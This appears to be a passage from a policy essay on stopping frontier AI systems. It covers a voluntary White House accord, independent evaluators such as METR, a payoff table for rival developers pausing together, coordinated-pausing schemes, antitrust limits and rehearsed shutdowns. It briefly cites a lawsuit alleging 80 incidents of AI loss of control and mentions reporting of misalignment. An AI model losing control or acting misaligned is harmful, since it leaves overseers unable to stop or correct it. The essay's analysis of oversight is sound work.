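On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers: the company runs its own controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and must see that the company fixes any problems. The government doesn't appoint the auditor or prescribe a method of testing.

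The board committee is the most useful layer for getting a system stopped, because its members can outrank the chief executive and needn't have approved the system. But the accord asks them to get problems fixed, and a company can do that, or claim to be doing it, while the system keeps running.

| Arrangement | Who looks | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's top tier, since October 2026 | METR | Report publicly, with narrow redactions |
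| OpenAI's pilots, from November 2026 | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire | Report, within scopes that OpenAI has agreed |
| Illinois, SB 315, from 2028 | An independent auditor | Audit each year and report |
| California, AB 1405 (passed by the legislature) | Registered auditors | Audit and report, under rules on independence |
| White House accord (voluntary) | An auditor or evaluator the company chooses | Report to a board committee, which oversees repairs |

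None of them can stop a system, but all can report, and their reports can matter a good deal because public bodies seldom ended a harmful system without outside pressure. Critics need evidence to apply that pressure. Regulators and courts, which have some power to order changes, also need evidence. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

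### When a company would stop if its rival did too

Even with evaluators and auditors, a company may still fear that a rival will carry on. O'Brien and colleagues warn that without cooperation across the industry, a company that pulls a model early may fall behind one that takes less care. Whether an agreement would help depends on what each company gains by breaking it.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model that may be dangerous. Stopping costs a company $200 million in delays. If only one stops, it also loses $100 million in business to the other. A serious accident at either company would damage both through lost trust and emergency regulation. The expected damage to each is $400 million if one company continues and $500 million if both do. The table gives A's result first, then B's, in hundreds of millions of dollars.

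| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | −2, −2 | −7, −3 |
| **A continues** | −3, −7 | −5, −5 |

If B continues, A loses 7 by stopping and 5 by continuing, so A continues. If B stops, A loses 2 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so A stops. Both companies would be better off stopping together, but each needs to believe the other will stop.

The table also shows how strong that belief has to be. If A thinks B will stop with probability *p*, A's average loss is 2*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from stopping and 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*) from continuing. The loss from stopping is smaller when *p* is above two-thirds. B's promise alone might not make A that confident, but it might if an evaluator can also see that B's machines are idle.

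Suppose instead that the company that continues alone takes $300 million in business rather than $100 million. If its rival stopped, it would lose $100 million by continuing and $200 million by stopping too. Each company would therefore prefer to continue even if it fully trusted the other to stop. An agreement to stop would need a penalty of more than $100 million for breaking it, a hundred times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

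The same trap appears if companies ignore harm to other people. If 1 in business is at stake and companies count only half the accident damage, continuing alone costs 1 and stopping together still costs 2. Making developers pay for the harm they cause could therefore help bring about a joint stop as much as an agreement between them would.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for stopping together in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

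1. Developers, or outsiders, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work.
4. The developers analyse the danger and add safeguards.
5. They resume the paused work only once they meet certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily and face public criticism if they don't. In another, they sign an agreement that sets out when all of them must pause. In a third, a shared auditor tests every member's models and tells all the members to pause if one model fails. In the strictest version, the law requires the tests and the pause.

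Scientists have managed a voluntary pause before. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following February. But these researchers were competing for discoveries and had little revenue to lose. Stock exchanges are a better precedent for companies that compete for customers. They halt trading together because rules approved by the regulator require them to, which is closest to the legal version.

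The scheme depends on tests that several companies accept, and a developer whose model passed may dispute a rival's result. Warning competitors also reveals that a dangerous capability is achievable, so the notice should describe the hazard without explaining how the model acquired the capability. A company far behind the leaders loses little by agreeing to pause work it hasn't reached, and could catch up in the meantime. A leading company will therefore want limits on what everyone else may do during the pause.

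Competition law is a serious obstacle to an agreement between companies. American and European law forbid agreements between competitors that unduly restrict competition, and a joint promise to delay new products could look like an agreement to limit supply. A safety motive may not protect the companies. In 1978 a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding prevented unsafe work, and the US Supreme Court rejected the argument. European law can exempt agreements that benefit consumers, but the companies would have to prove that theirs qualified.

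The four versions carry different amounts of legal risk. A company that decides alone to pause takes less risk, because it hasn't agreed to anything with a rival. A shared auditor is riskier, because competitors could be coordinating through the auditor. A legal duty to pause largely removes the risk, because the government would be imposing the restriction.

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could become something like a shared auditor. But the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one of them from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. METR could send separate teams, but they would need permission to tell each other at least whether a promised pause had begun.

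### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The leading AI companies endorsed part of this idea in July 2026, when they signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios observed in August that the companies had settled on the blander word "pacing", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended the idea, arguing that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, by choice or because it has to, not a delay of fixed length.

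Toner's version avoids pauses that have no purpose. But it also lets one company say it is pacing itself while another with the same evidence carries on, so a rival deciding whether to stop learns little from that claim. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom thinks how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment.

Trump's government could require a joint stop, but according to the CNBC report, he has been unwilling to slow the industry and has praised its leaders for "tremendous self-policing". There are better arguments against a slowdown than self-policing. Lehane, who wants common rules on when development should slow or stop, concedes that dangerous capabilities won't stay confined to a few laboratories and that advanced AI could speed up the search for new medicines. A long pause by a few American companies could delay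 those benefits while developers elsewhere caught up.

In the payoff table, a third company that never stops leaves A and B exposed to an accident even after both have accepted the delay. Lehane's answer is to seek compatible standards abroad. The objection is much weaker against a two-week pause to repair a known fault, which would reduce anyone's lead only slightly and which OpenAI has shown it can survive.

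### Practice and public records

People are more willing to stop a system if they have done it before and nothing terrible happened. Google practised stopping Chubby, an internal service that other programs use to coordinate their work. Chubby failed so rarely that engineers built programs that couldn't run without it, so Google switched it off briefly in any quarter in which it hadn't failed enough by accident. Teams that depended on it too heavily found out during a planned outage and could fix their programs.

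An organisation that uses AI can do the same with its fallback, as the Marlow Street triage protocol does with its quarterly and yearly stops. Rehearsals make stopping less disruptive and let managers measure the disruption instead of guessing at it. They can also mislead. A hospital that practises only on quiet mornings will learn little about a Saturday night, and staff who know that a stop will end in 30 minutes can postpone work they would have to do during a real one.

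Each time a trigger fires, the organisation should publish what happened, even if someone decided to keep the system running. An entry for the benefits agency might read: "3 March: recheck found 19 wrong refusals. Tool stopped at 5 p.m. Cause: new landlord form. Restarted nine days later, after a test on 500 cases found 11 errors." After two years, residents could see how often the triggers fired, how many alarms were false and how often managers overruled the triggers.

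OpenAI says it is developing a framework for reporting consequential cases of misalignment, and Lehane hopes it will inform federal rules. But reports of incidents alone would omit the cases a board most needs to know about, in which a trigger fired and somebody ignored it without visible harm. A manager embarrassed by frequent entries may also raise a threshold to reduce them, so the record should list every change to the triggers, with the date, the reason and the name of whoever approved it.
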